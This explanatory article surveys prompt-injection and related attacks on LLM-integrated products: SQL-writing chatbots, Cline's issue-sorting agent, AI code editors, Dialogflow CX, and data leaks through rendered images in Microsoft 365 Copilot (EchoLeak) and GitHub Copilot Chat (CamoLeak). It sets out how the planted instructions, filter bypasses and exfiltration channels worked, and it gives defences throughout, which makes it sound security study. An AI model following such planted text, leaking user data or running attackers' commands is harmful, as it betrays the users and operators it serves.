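# Application-specific vulnerabilities in LLM-integrated tools and interfaces

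## What makes a vulnerability specific to one application?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts the text that follows. It cannot open a mailbox, query a database or send a message by itself. An LLM-integrated application, such as an email assistant, coding agent or shopping chatbot, adds ordinary software that assembles the model's input and then acts on the output or displays it.

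Attackers can do more harm through an LLM-integrated product than through a bare model, because the product connects the model's output to data they can steal or systems they can damage. Some of the resulting vulnerabilities appear in every product that runs the same model. A vulnerability is specific to one product when it depends on the tools the developers gave the model, the permissions on those tools, the layout of the prompt, or the code that displays the answer. An attack that relies on one of these details often fails on another product that runs the same model.

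### One request through an email assistant

When a user types "summarise my latest emails" into an assistant, the interface is the part of the application that takes in the request and later displays the answer. The harness is the software around the model that builds its context, offers it tools, and authorises and runs its actions. A tool is a function the model can call through the harness, such as one that searches a mailbox or sends a message. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components, including context and memory, tool interfaces, permissions and sandboxing (the technical limits on which files and networks the agent can reach). It excludes the model's weights and the environment the agent acts on.

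The harness starts by assembling the prompt. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, a study of 63 real email agents, describe what the model has to work with at any given step $t$ by listing four items:

$$C_t = (P_{sys}, I_u, M_t, \Omega).$$

$P_{sys}$ is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions about the assistant's role. $I_u$ is the user's request, $M_t$ is the mailbox content the harness has loaded so far, and $\Omega$ is the set of available tools. $M_t$ may be empty at the first step, so the model needs to fetch mail before it can summarise anything.

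The model calls a tool by emitting a structured request that contains the tool's name and a set of arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness extracts the arguments, checks whether its rules allow the action, runs the function and appends the result to the conversation. It then calls the model again, and repeats this process until the model returns something other than a tool request, such as a summary, which the interface displays. Displaying the summary can also trigger an action, because the interface may fetch an image from a server if the summary contains the markup for one.

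The model receives a description of each tool and the result of each call, but never the code behind the tool. Suppose two email assistants use the same model and give it the same description of a sending tool, but one sends messages immediately while the other saves a draft for the user to approve. The same model output that leaks a document through the first assistant produces only an odd-looking draft in the second. Neither the model's provider nor the user can easily see what the application did. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the provider never sees the user's original query, only the prompt the application built from it, and that the user cannot tell the model's raw response from what the application made of it.

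### How planted text takes hold

Suppose a stranger sends the user an email that contains, among ordinary sentences, an instruction to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The harness loads this email into $M_t$ along with the rest. The model then receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's text as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes.

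In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. A database distinguishes between commands it executes and values it stores, and programmers can enforce that distinction with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets a user's input as a command. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. In David C's example, a candidate applies through a recruiting tool that scores CVs and hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that instruction. Developers can make the attack harder by training the model to give instructions priority over data or by marking untrusted passages, but the model still has no built-in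 distinction between the two. David C therefore thinks nobody may ever eliminate the problem the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection.

Security researchers call this prompt injection. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes two forms in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the application's user and types in the hostile instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants them in something the application will read, and the user is often the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and described several ways to deliver the planted text, or payload. An attacker can put it on a web page that a search will retrieve, email it to the target, or trick users into pasting it in themselves.

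An attacker needs both a source and a sink, two terms that OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) borrows from conventional security analysis. A source is a way for untrusted content to enter and influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. OpenAI's example is a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported. The source was an email, posing as a follow-up about restructuring materials, which told the assistant that it had full authorisation to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The sink was the assistant's ability to transmit data to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request about the day's emails.

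An exploit chain is the full sequence of steps from source to harm, and an attack fails if any step fails. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send an unauthorised message. A submission counted only if the assistant's search retrieved the email, the defences failed to flag it, and the model called the sending tool with exactly the right arguments. In the easiest level, the harness always loaded the attacker's email. In harder levels, a retrieval component picked the ten emails most relevant to the user's question, so a payload that could have steered the model failed if its email was not among those ten, because the model never saw it.

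### Three places for a weakness

It helps to sort weaknesses by the component that contains them. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) criticises the usual sorting by attack type because a designer cannot tell from a label like "prompt injection" which component is vulnerable or where to put a control. Chu proposes seven layers, but three locations are enough to identify what is specific to one application: the model, a component that many products share, and the application's own code and configuration.

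A weakness in a model is present in every product that uses the model. OpenAI recalls that early attacks could consist of editing a Wikipedia article to include direct instructions to any AI agent that visited it. Models that had not been trained against such attacks often followed the instructions. The weakness was in the models rather than in any one product, so better training reduces it in every product that adopts the new version.

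Shared components are the frameworks, libraries and protocols that developers use to build their harnesses. LangChain is a popular framework. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68664*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, two LangChain functions that convert data for storage failed to neutralise a marker reserved for the framework's own objects. If a user's data contained the marker, LangChain later loaded that data as a trusted object. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) describes the consequence as extraction of secrets. The error is in ordinary code, so changing the model would not correct it. Any product that passed user-controlled data through those functions was potentially exposed until it moved to a patched version.

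The remaining weaknesses are specific to one application. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, in which a single email caused Microsoft Copilot to exfiltrate files. The attack required a model that followed instructions in email, but Copilot also had to have access to the files and a way to send their contents out. Those were properties of Microsoft's product, so an assistant with the same model but no file access could not have leaked the files.

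Some vulnerabilities have both shared and application-specific causes. Gertler and colleagues mention a reported vulnerability in Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, that arose when developers connected it to the database service Supabase through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to models. The workflow did not separate text submitted by outside users from commands the agent was meant to trust, so an outsider could submit text that made the agent act on the database with whatever permissions it had. The protocol is shared and the susceptibility to planted text comes from the model, but the danger came from giving this agent those database permissions while it read text from outside users.

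"Application-specific" is best read as a description of an exploit chain. A chain is specific to one application if at least one of its necessary links exists only there. Most indirect injections also need the model to follow the planted text, which is a general weakness, so the same incident can look like a model problem to one analyst and a product problem to another. Both can be right, because they are describing different links. The distinction matters for repair, since Microsoft could break a chain like EchoLeak by closing the route out of Copilot without making the model any less likely to follow planted text, but that fix would not protect other companies' assistants.

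### Where the claim comes from

The general claim that attacks on integrated tools and interfaces are application-specific comes from a short passage in *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024). The paper surveys 129 papers on red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before real adversaries do. Lin, Mu and colleagues reason that because tools and interfaces are often application-specific, "these methods are often application-specific" too. They give only one example, work by Pedro and colleagues in which a model produced unsafe database queries, and cite no measurement of how often an attack on one product works on another.

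The tools that LLM applications use are often specific to one application. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool use on its platform involves functions that customers define for their own application's logic. But Anthropic also publishes standard tools for running shell commands, editing files and controlling a browser, which many products can adopt.

The step from premise to conclusion is weaker, because "methods" could mean the exact payload, with its tool names and arguments, or the general technique. The technique of getting a model to write a destructive query applies to any product that lets a model query a database, but the wording that achieves it and the table worth destroying carry over less easily. In the same part of the survey, Lin and colleagues also state that applications inherit the vulnerabilities of the underlying model. Their claim about methods is a plausible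 hypothesis about part of the exploit chain, but it needs to be tested.

Such a test would be a form of red-teaming. In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) compare benchmark evaluation to running a program's existing tests, and red-teaming to finding bugs and writing new tests for them. They also hold that red-teaming must cover the whole application, since retrieval systems, filters and external tools all add complexity beyond the model.

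The usual unit of measurement is the attack success rate (ASR), which Lin and colleagues define as

$$ASR = \frac{\sum_i I(Q_i)}{|D|},$$

where $D$ is the set of test queries and $I(Q_i)$ equals 1 if attack $Q_i$ succeeds and 0 if it does not. Researchers disagree about what counts as success. Some look for the absence of refusal phrases and others ask a second model to judge. The denominator matters as much. Wu and colleagues' email attack succeeded in 353 of 480 controlled trials, an ASR of 73.54% per attempt. When they turned to real products and allowed repeated tries, the attack eventually hijacked all 63, usually within two attempts. Counted by application, that is 100%. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who compares one study's attempts with another's applications will learn nothing.

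### Two meanings of transfer

The word "transfer" causes similar confusion. In most of the literature, it means that the same attack still works when the model changes. NIST defines a transferable attack as one that affects models beyond the one on which it was found. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measures transfer as the fraction of tasks hijacked on a source model that the attacker can also hijack on a target model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an analysis of a large public competition, likewise replays 2,679 attacks against a series of models.

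An attack transfers across applications if it still works after a change of harness, tools or interface. This is the kind of transfer relevant to Lin and colleagues' claim, and researchers have studied it much less. Abdelnabi and colleagues took attacks that contestants had written for the email assistant and tried them on a simple coding agent and on file-management tasks, where a fair share succeeded. In some of these experiments they paraphrased the attacks to suit the new setting, so the successes there show that the technique transferred, but not the original wording.

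A high rate of transfer across models is no evidence of transfer across applications, because a payload can work on every model and still fail in every other application if it depends on a tool that only one product has. *Learning to Inject* (2026) tests what it calls cross-task transfer by training attack strings against one small model and then trying them on other models with different user tasks and attacker goals. This is a reasonable imitation of an attacker who reuses strings across deployments, but if the success rate drops, either the new model or the new task could be responsible. To find out how much depends on the application, a tester has to keep the model fixed and change the harness around it.

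## How do attacks work through an application's tools?

Attacks through tools follow the same steps. Untrusted text enters the prompt, the model writes a tool request that serves the attacker, the harness runs the request, and the operation takes effect with the tool's permissions. Products differ most in which requests the harness runs without human approval and in what the tool is permitted to access or change.

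### Database tools

Lin and colleagues gave one example for their claim, a chatbot that queries a database. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Pedro, Carreira and colleagues built a small job-posting website with such a chatbot, using LangChain and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The database had one table of users and one of job postings.

LangChain answers a question by filling in a template. The template holds some instructions, the layout of the tables and the user's question, followed by three fields to complete in order: a query in SQL (the standard language for databases), the query's result, and an answer. After the model writes the query, LangChain stops it before it can invent a result, runs the query on the database, pastes the returned rows into the result field and calls the model again to write the answer. An attacker can therefore insert text into the prompt through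 either the question or the returned rows.

The chatbot's database connection could run any statement on any table, and the default template contained no rule against doing so. Pedro and colleagues asked the chatbot to delete the user table, change another user's phone number and list everyone's details, and it complied with each request in all 30 attempts. The phone number request was in plain English and contained no SQL, so a filter that looks for database commands in the user's message would have missed it.

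They then added rules to the template. One rule instructed the model to produce only queries that read data, and to write "REFUSE" if a user asked for anything else. This rule worked against a message that simply told the model to ignore its instructions, but it failed when the message imitated the template's own fields and included a fake record of the forbidden command succeeding, because the model continued the pattern. Another rule limited each user to their own rows. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query that required each row to match both user IDs, so it returned nothing. But when the attacker claimed to be user 2, the model dropped the condition that protected user 2's data. Both bypasses worked in every attempt.

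An attacker can manipulate the chatbot's answers without talking to it. Anyone could submit a job posting to the site, and the posting's description would enter the prompt whenever another user asked about jobs. One planted description included a statement that the true answer was that no jobs existed. LangChain's basic version of the chatbot, which runs one query per question, gave that answer every time, and its "agent" version, which can run several, gave it in 60% of attempts.

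The agent version was open to a worse attack. A second planted description imitated the end of a finished answer, then added a new question asking to change another user's email address. The agent ran the update, returned to the victim's original question and left the planted posting out of its reply. An attacker who controls an account's email address can usually take over the account. The basic chatbot could not carry out this attack because it stops after one query.

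Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six other models. The attacks worked on every model that could run the chatbot reliably, except that the multi-query attack failed on GPT-4 and only partly worked on two others. The researchers had to rewrite most of the prompts for these models, all of which date from 2023 or earlier, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often the same wording would work on current models.

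The defences have aged better, because the strongest of them do not depend on the model. Pedro and colleagues tested four on an online bookshop to which they had added a chatbot:

- **Database permissions.** The developer gives the chatbot its own database role, which can only read. The database then rejects any deletion or update, whatever the model writes. This stopped every attack that changed data, including the account hijack, but a read-only role can still read other people's rows.
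- **Query rewriting.** A program replaces each sensitive table in the model's query with a smaller one that contains only the rows the current user may see. A request for all email addresses becomes `SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS permitted`, which returns one address. This stopped the attacks on other users' data and took about two milliseconds per query.
- **Preloading.** The application puts the user's own data into the prompt in advance, so that the model has no need to query for it. This stopped the same attacks as rewriting, but long records make the prompt expensive.
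- **A guard model.** A second model inspects the returned rows for planted instructions before the first model sees them. It added 0.35 to 0.51 seconds per question.

Only the guard stopped the planted claim that no jobs existed. That attack uses a permitted query on permitted rows, so neither the database nor the rewriting program blocks it. But the guard is the weakest of the four defenses, because it is a language model reading hostile text.

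Later work has mostly moved further toward checks outside the model. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that makes its PostgreSQL connection read-only as soon as it opens and returns at most 50 rows by default. A database role without write permission is safer than a read-only setting, because a PostgreSQL session can change its own read-only setting but can't give itself rights that its role lacks. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into queries, also recommends read-only execution, along with parameterised queries and output validation. Parameterised queries help only if a developer has fixed the form of the query in advance, because when the model writes the whole statement, there is no trusted template for the user's values.

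Planted text in the rows is harder to deal with. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) treats it as a question of which data may flow into the prompt, and states a policy that the database itself could enforce. For a query $Q$ on a database $D$,

$$\forall o \in Q(D),\ \forall v \in D:\ (v \leadsto o) \Rightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{Unsanitized}(v).$$

Under this policy, any stored text $v$ that contributes to an output row $o$ must have been sanitised. The agent can write any query, but someone still has to decide what counts as sanitised, which is the main difficulty with free text such as a job description.

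*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) examines a stricter design, in which the model writes a query and some analysis code but never receives the data. Instructions hidden in the database then can't influence any model, but the model also can't check whether the results answer the question. The design doesn't prevent users from retrieving data they shouldn't have, so it also needs permissions or query rewriting.

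### Coding tools

A coding agent usually has a shell tool, which runs any command the model writes. An attacker is then limited mainly by the permissions of the account the agent runs under and the approvals the harness requires.

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that millions of developers have installed in their code editors. In December 2025, its maintainers set up an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to sort the bug reports ("issues") that people open on Cline's GitHub page. *Clinejection*, a February 2026 disclosure by the security researcher adnanthekhan, explains how a stranger could have used this agent to publish malware under Cline's name.

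The harness copied each issue's title into the prompt. Its settings let anyone with a GitHub account trigger the agent, and gave the agent a shell. An attacker could therefore run code by writing a title that looked like an error message and included a request to install a helper package. Packages can run scripts during installation, and the model had no chance to inspect them. In tests on a copy of the repository, Claude complied every time.

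So far the attacker would have gained little. The sorting job held a restricted GitHub token and a key for Anthropic's service. To get further, the attacker needed several other features of Cline's setup:

1. Automated jobs in the repository shared a cache of downloaded files. The sorting job could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the legitimate entries, and then put poisoned ones in their place.
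2. The job that published a test version of Cline every night loaded its software components from that cache.
3. The nightly job's publishing credentials also worked for the main release, because the extension marketplaces tie a credential to the publisher and not to one extension.

If the nightly job had downloaded fresh copies of its components, the same issue title would have let an attacker steal an API key from Cline instead of its release credentials.

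adnanthekhan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, got no substantive answer, and published on February 9. Cline removed the sorting agent the same day and stopped using the cache in its publishing jobs. It also replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed credential active. On February 17 an unknown person used it to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000 in eight hours.

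The evidence does not establish that the attacker got the credential through the planted issue title, although that article treats this as fact. adnanthekhan demonstrated only the first step, in a copy of the repository, and found signs that somebody had poisoned Cline's cache around the start of February. adnanthekhan only presumes that the same person got in through an issue title, though it is the obvious explanation, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* also qualifies the claim with "reportedly".

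Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes a similar case at Google, which also began with text in a public GitHub issue. The text redirected an agent built on Google's Gemini command-line tool. The researchers then used a leaked credentials file and a faulty list of permitted tools to gain editing rights over a Google Cloud project. Cline's fix of keeping the cache away from publishing jobs would not have stopped this attack.

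An agent that can only edit files can also do damage. Over six months in 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk found more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI-assisted code editors, which he named IDEsaster. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attacks combine planted text, a tool call that the harness approves automatically, and an ordinary editor feature that predates AI. The planted text can sit in a source file, a README, a pasted link or even a file name.

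Editors run other programs, for example to check code for errors, and look up the location of those programs in a settings file. In one group of attacks, the planted text gets the agent to change the location so that it points to the attacker's program, which the editor later runs as part of its normal work. Marzouk found this in GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed and Claude Code. A variant in Copilot, Cursor and Roo Code changes the file that describes a whole workspace, which can override the settings of the folders in it.

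Both attacks need the harness to let the agent write files without asking the user. The products allowed this inside the workspace by default, so many users will have met this condition without choosing to. Another group of attacks needs an editor that automatically downloads a schema (a description of the expected format) for certain files. The agent reads a secret and writes a file whose schema address contains it. When the editor requests the schema, it sends the secret to the attacker. This kind of leak belongs with interface vulnerabilities, because the interface fetches images and links in much the same way.

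IDEsaster describes attacks that are specific to a family of products rather than to a single application. Marzouk was most surprised that several of the attack chains worked against every AI editor tested. Many of these products are extensions or modified versions of the same editor, Visual Studio Code, and they inherit its settings files and treat them as trusted. The same attack can therefore work on products in this family that come from different companies or use different models.

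A controlled experiment also shows the importance of automatic approval. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran six coding agents with the same model, GLM-5.2, on 23 programming tasks with malicious material added. They switched the agents' own security settings on and off and checked the final state of the system to see whether each attack had worked. Turning on automatic approval raised the attack success rate across trials from 29.2% to 95.6%. The agents also finished more of their legitimate tasks with it on, which is presumably why people use it.

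Cutting off network access reduced attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also reduced task completion by 24.5 percentage points. Read-only mode reduced attack success from 8.3% to 0.8% and task completion by 34 points. Blocking a list of dangerous commands didn't reduce task completion, but Zhu and colleagues found cases where an agent could perform a forbidden operation through another tool or command that the harness still allowed. Read-only access is therefore a poor fix for an agent whose job is to change files, though it barely limits a chatbot that answers questions from a database.

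### The confused deputy

The agent that sorted issues in Cline's repository was what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for a caller who lacks it. A stranger on GitHub has no right to run commands in Cline's build system, but the agent did, and it followed instructions in the title of the stranger's issue. The job-site chatbot is also a confused deputy. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026), which extends the analysis of Pedro and colleagues to other classic web flaws, notes that the attacker in that case is an outside web user with no direct access to the database.

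The usual remedy for a confused deputy is to have it act with the caller's authority instead of its own. Query rewriting does this for a database. The model can write any query, but the rewritten query can read only the data that the user is allowed to read. Under the same approach, Cline's agent would have had only the rights of an ordinary GitHub user, who can read the code and comment on an issue.

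In a confused-deputy attack, the program tricked into misusing its authority can be ordinary software rather than a language model. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-12952* describes such a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google service that companies use to build customer-service chatbots. The flaw was in its webhooks, the calls that a chatbot makes to outside services. Without planting a prompt, a developer with permission to edit webhooks on only one chatbot could configure them to use the access token of Dialogflow's own service account, which worked across the whole project. Google fixed the flaw in February 2025.

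A more serious flaw in the same product became public in July 2026. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes an attack that needed one permission, the right to edit the "playbook" of a single chatbot. A playbook sets out the steps of a conversation and can include blocks of Python code. Google ran these blocks in an environment shared by all such chatbots in a customer's project. The file that controlled how the blocks ran was in the same environment, and any block could overwrite it.

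So an attacker could write a block that replaced this file with a modified version. From then on, whenever any chatbot in the project used a code block, the attacker's code ran and could read the conversation so far, send it to an outside server, and make the chatbot post messages, such as a request to log in again. The attacker could then restore the original block, so the console looked normal while the modified file kept running. Google's logs did not record the change.

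The term "confused deputy" fits this case a little loosely, because nobody tricked a model and the code block ran as designed. It still applies because the shared environment had access to every chatbot's conversations, and someone with rights to only one chatbot could use that access. The Hacker News (2026) points out that a permission that looked like a right to edit content actually let its holder run code. It adds that the realistic attacker is an insider or someone with a stolen developer account, which makes the flaw much harder to reach than Cline's. Google fully resolved it in June 2026, seven months after Varonis reported it, and neither company knows of any real attack.

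A platform's defaults can also give an agent overly broad permissions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compromised a single agent on Google's Vertex AI platform and found that the agent's default permissions gave access to data elsewhere in the customer's project and to restricted source code in a project belonging to Google.

### Pushing an application outside its task

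An application without powerful tools still gives its users access to a language model, which can do far more than the developer intended. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Jailbreak*, measured how well developers keep this general ability in check, in a study for the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). They distinguish three failures:

- **Capability downgrade:** an input makes the application do its own task badly. A CV might contain text that gets an unqualified candidate through an automated screening.
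- **Capability upgrade:** the application performs tasks outside its purpose, such as a translation feature that writes code. The operator pays for the use.
- **Capability jailbreak:** the application escapes both the developer's limits and the model's own safety training, and carries out malicious tasks.

The study covered the 50 most popular applications from each of four platforms: OpenAI's GPTs store, ByteDance's Coze, Baidu's AgentBuilder and the independent platform Poe. One had disappeared by the time of testing, which left 199. A second model, GPT-4o, judged whether each application had completed a task, and human reviewers agreed with it in 283 of 300 sampled cases.

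Of the 199 applications, 144 (72.4%) counted as open to capability upgrade because they completed tasks from at least 15 of 20 categories. Under adversarial prompts, 178 (89.4%) completed at least one malicious task, and 17 did so when asked directly. These rates are per application and allow up to three tries after a refusal. Zhang and colleagues measured downgrade on six small open models, not on the applications. They used 2,790 pairs of inputs, with and without misleading text, which caused errors in 24% to 36% of pairs.

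The upgrade figure is the hardest to interpret. A tutoring chatbot that also answers questions about the weather is working outside its assigned task, but the harm is mostly a larger bill for its operator. The researchers also chose the threshold of 15 categories themselves. The differences between applications are more informative than the total. On the GPTs store, 49 of 50 applications passed the threshold, partly because OpenAI supplies web search and image generation by default, whether or not the developer needs them. The 27 applications that failed to answer simple general questions rarely did anything else outside their purpose. Some of these ran a fixed sequence of steps or accepted only certain kinds of input and output. Others had the model check that each question was on topic, but this was less reliable, and users got around the same kind of check elsewhere.

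Instructions in the prompt also helped. When Zhang and colleagues added explicit limits to a deliberately unrestricted application, the number of out-of-scope tasks it performed fell by between 5.3% and 80%, depending on the platform and the model. The largest drop was on AgentBuilder, from 15 kinds of task to 3. Of the 11,176 public prompts in the study, 43% contained no limits.

The table sets out the main cases by the parts of the chain that a developer can change.

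| Tool | Source | Sink | Condition peculiar to the application | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database query (Pedro and colleagues) | Chat message or stored job description | SQL statement on the live database | The chatbot's connection could read and change every table | Read-only role, query rewriting; a guard model for planted answers |
| Shell in Cline's issue-sorting agent | Title of a public issue | Command in the build system | Any account could trigger the agent, and the release job shared its cache | Cline removed the agent and took the cache out of its publishing jobs |
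| File editing in AI code editors (IDEsaster) | Source file, README, link or file name | Settings file that names a program to run | The harness approved file writes automatically, and the editor trusted its settings | Approval for changes to settings, sandboxed commands |
| Webhook in Dialogflow CX | Configuration by a developer with limited rights | Request that carries the service account's token | Webhook editors could select a token with wider rights than their own | Google's server-side fix |
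| Code block in Dialogflow CX (Rogue Agent) | Python code from an account with edit rights | File that controls every code block in the project | All chatbots shared one environment, and any block could overwrite its files | Google's patch; customers can audit who holds the edit permission |
| Model and default plugins in public chatbots (Zhang and colleagues) | User's message | Off-task or malicious use of the model | Loose prompt limits and plugins the task did not need | Fixed workflows, explicit limits, fewer plugins |

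## How do attacks work through what an application displays and fetches?

An application can leak data even if its model has no tool for sending anything. The model writes an answer, the interface turns part of it into an image or a link, and the user's browser requests the address behind it. If the address contains a secret, whoever runs the server there receives it. The schema leak in AI code editors worked the same way, except that the agent first had to write a file.

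### How an image carries data out

Most chat interfaces let the model format its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists, links and images. The interface converts a line such as `![logo](https://example.com/logo.png)` into an HTML image tag, and the browser usually requests the image from that address as soon as the tag appears on the page, without waiting for a click. A web address can carry extra text, and servers routinely log the full address of every request. So an attacker can plant an instruction telling the model to end its answer with an image from the attacker's server, even a single transparent pixel, and to put private information in the image's address.

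This flaw has been known since at least 2023. Embrace The Red's blog post from that year, *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, notes that Microsoft had already fixed it in Bing Chat and Anthropic in Claude, while OpenAI had declined to fix it in ChatGPT. The post rated the Azure case only medium in severity because the playground could leak data but did not yet have integrations that could bring a stranger's text into the prompt.

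Microsoft (2025) lists three other ways for planted instructions to get data out. The model can write a link that the user has to click, call a tool that sends or publishes data, or use a covert channel, where the attacker learns something from whether the application called a tool.

Two defences are common against leaks through images and links. One is a filter that removes outside addresses from the answer before the user sees it. The other is a content security policy (CSP), a set of rules that a website sends to the browser, including a list of the domains from which the page may load images. The browser refuses to load images from anywhere else, whatever the model writes. Microsoft calls a defence deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, and probabilistic if it only makes success less likely. A CSP is deterministic, but it guarantees only that the browser will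 load images from allowed domains, and it doesn't control what the servers at those domains do with the requests.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and Teams chats. Outsiders cannot prompt it directly, but they can email an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at the security company Aim used one email to get data out.

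The email first had to reach the model. Copilot searches for material relevant to the user's question and adds it to the prompt, so it would retrieve an email about one topic only for questions close to that topic. The researchers wrote a long email that repeated their instructions under headings about ordinary office matters, such as onboarding and leave, expecting the search system to split it into pieces. They did not know how Copilot's search worked, but in their tests it retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

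Microsoft also had a classifier meant to catch planted instructions before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient without mentioning an AI. This is hard to prevent because genuine business email is full of instructions to the recipient. They told the reader to build a web address from the most sensitive information in the model's context. They also told the reader never to refer to the email, for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not cite it as a source.

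Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the organisation made the model use data from inside it. The attack could take anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched, so how much an attacker got depended partly on what the victim had asked about.

The attack next had to get past a filter that removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers. The filter caught the usual Markdown notation, which puts the address in brackets straight after the text, but missed the reference style, which puts a label in the text and the address on a separate line. The interface still displayed links and images written in the reference style. The user had to click a link for the attack to work, but the browser requested images automatically.

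The remaining defense was the CSP, which blocked images from the attacker's server. But it allowed many other domains, most of them Microsoft's, and the researchers searched these for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it required the victim to first accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that didn't require an invitation. The browser requested an "image" from Teams, which the CSP allowed, and the request included the attacker's address with the secret embedded in it. A Teams server then fetched that address, which sent the secret to the attacker.

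People call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the victim did not have to click anything or even open the email. The victim did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, but someone who uses Copilot every day would probably do so eventually.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date Microsoft's fix to May and the public disclosure to June 11. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's official record, available from the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), describes the flaw as "AI command injection" and scores its severity at 9.3 out of 10, with no privileges or user interaction required. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that lists no known exploitation.

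The record does not show which step in the attack chain Microsoft blocked. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from incoming external content, and that Microsoft added options to exclude external messages from some of Copilot's work.

Accounts differ on how new EchoLeak was. Ravia presents it as the first practical attack of its kind on an LLM application. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison is right about the general pattern, which dates from 2023. Aim added a way past each of Microsoft's defences, and most of that work was specific to Copilot.

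### CamoLeak in GitHub Copilot Chat

In June 2025, while EchoLeak was becoming public, a researcher at Legit Security found a similar leak in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions about code on GitHub. The company's *CamoLeak* describes the attack, which needed a very different way to send the data out.

The planted instructions came from a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. GitHub lets authors put comments in the description that the page does not display. When another user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, Copilot read the hidden comment too. Copilot works with the permissions of the user who asks, so the instructions could direct it to that user's private code.

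GitHub's CSP allowed images only from GitHub's own domains. GitHub runs a service called Camo that fetches outside images, but it is much stricter than the Teams service. When someone publishes a page with an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with a Camo address that has a cryptographic signature. Camo rejects any address without a valid signature. The model cannot produce signatures, so it cannot write a secret into a new Camo address while it answers.

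The researcher got the signatures in advance by having GitHub's own programming interface sign a separate address for each letter and symbol, all leading to the researcher's server. The hidden comment contained this list and instructions for Copilot to spell out the private text as a row of images. The browser then requested the images, and although no single address contained the private text, the researcher could read it from the sequence of requests in the server's log.

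This is slower than EchoLeak, which could put a whole phrase into one address. With a list of $k$ symbols, each image carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, or 6 bits for 64 symbols. A text of $n$ characters takes $n$ images. The researcher still extracted the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from a private project, and also had Copilot search the victim's code for cloud access keys and leak the result.

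GitHub fixed the flaw by August 14, 2025, by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. Willison reports in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that an earlier version of the leak affected Copilot Chat in the code editor VS Code, and that GitHub responded by blocking only images from untrusted domains. That rule would not have stopped CamoLeak, because Camo is one of GitHub's own domains.

### Moving either attack to the other product

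Microsoft owns GitHub, and both assistants are named Copilot, but an attacker would have had to rebuild most of either exploit to use it on the other product.

| Step | EchoLeak | CamoLeak | What an attacker would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting the text | Email to an employee | Hidden comment in a pull request | The source, in both directions |
| Getting it into the prompt | Long email that matches many questions | The user asks about that pull request | Moving to Microsoft 365 means adding text that the search will match; moving to GitHub makes that text unnecessary |
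| Avoiding detection | Instructions written as if for a person | Comment that the page does not display | Moving to Microsoft 365 means rewording, because a classifier can read text that people cannot see |
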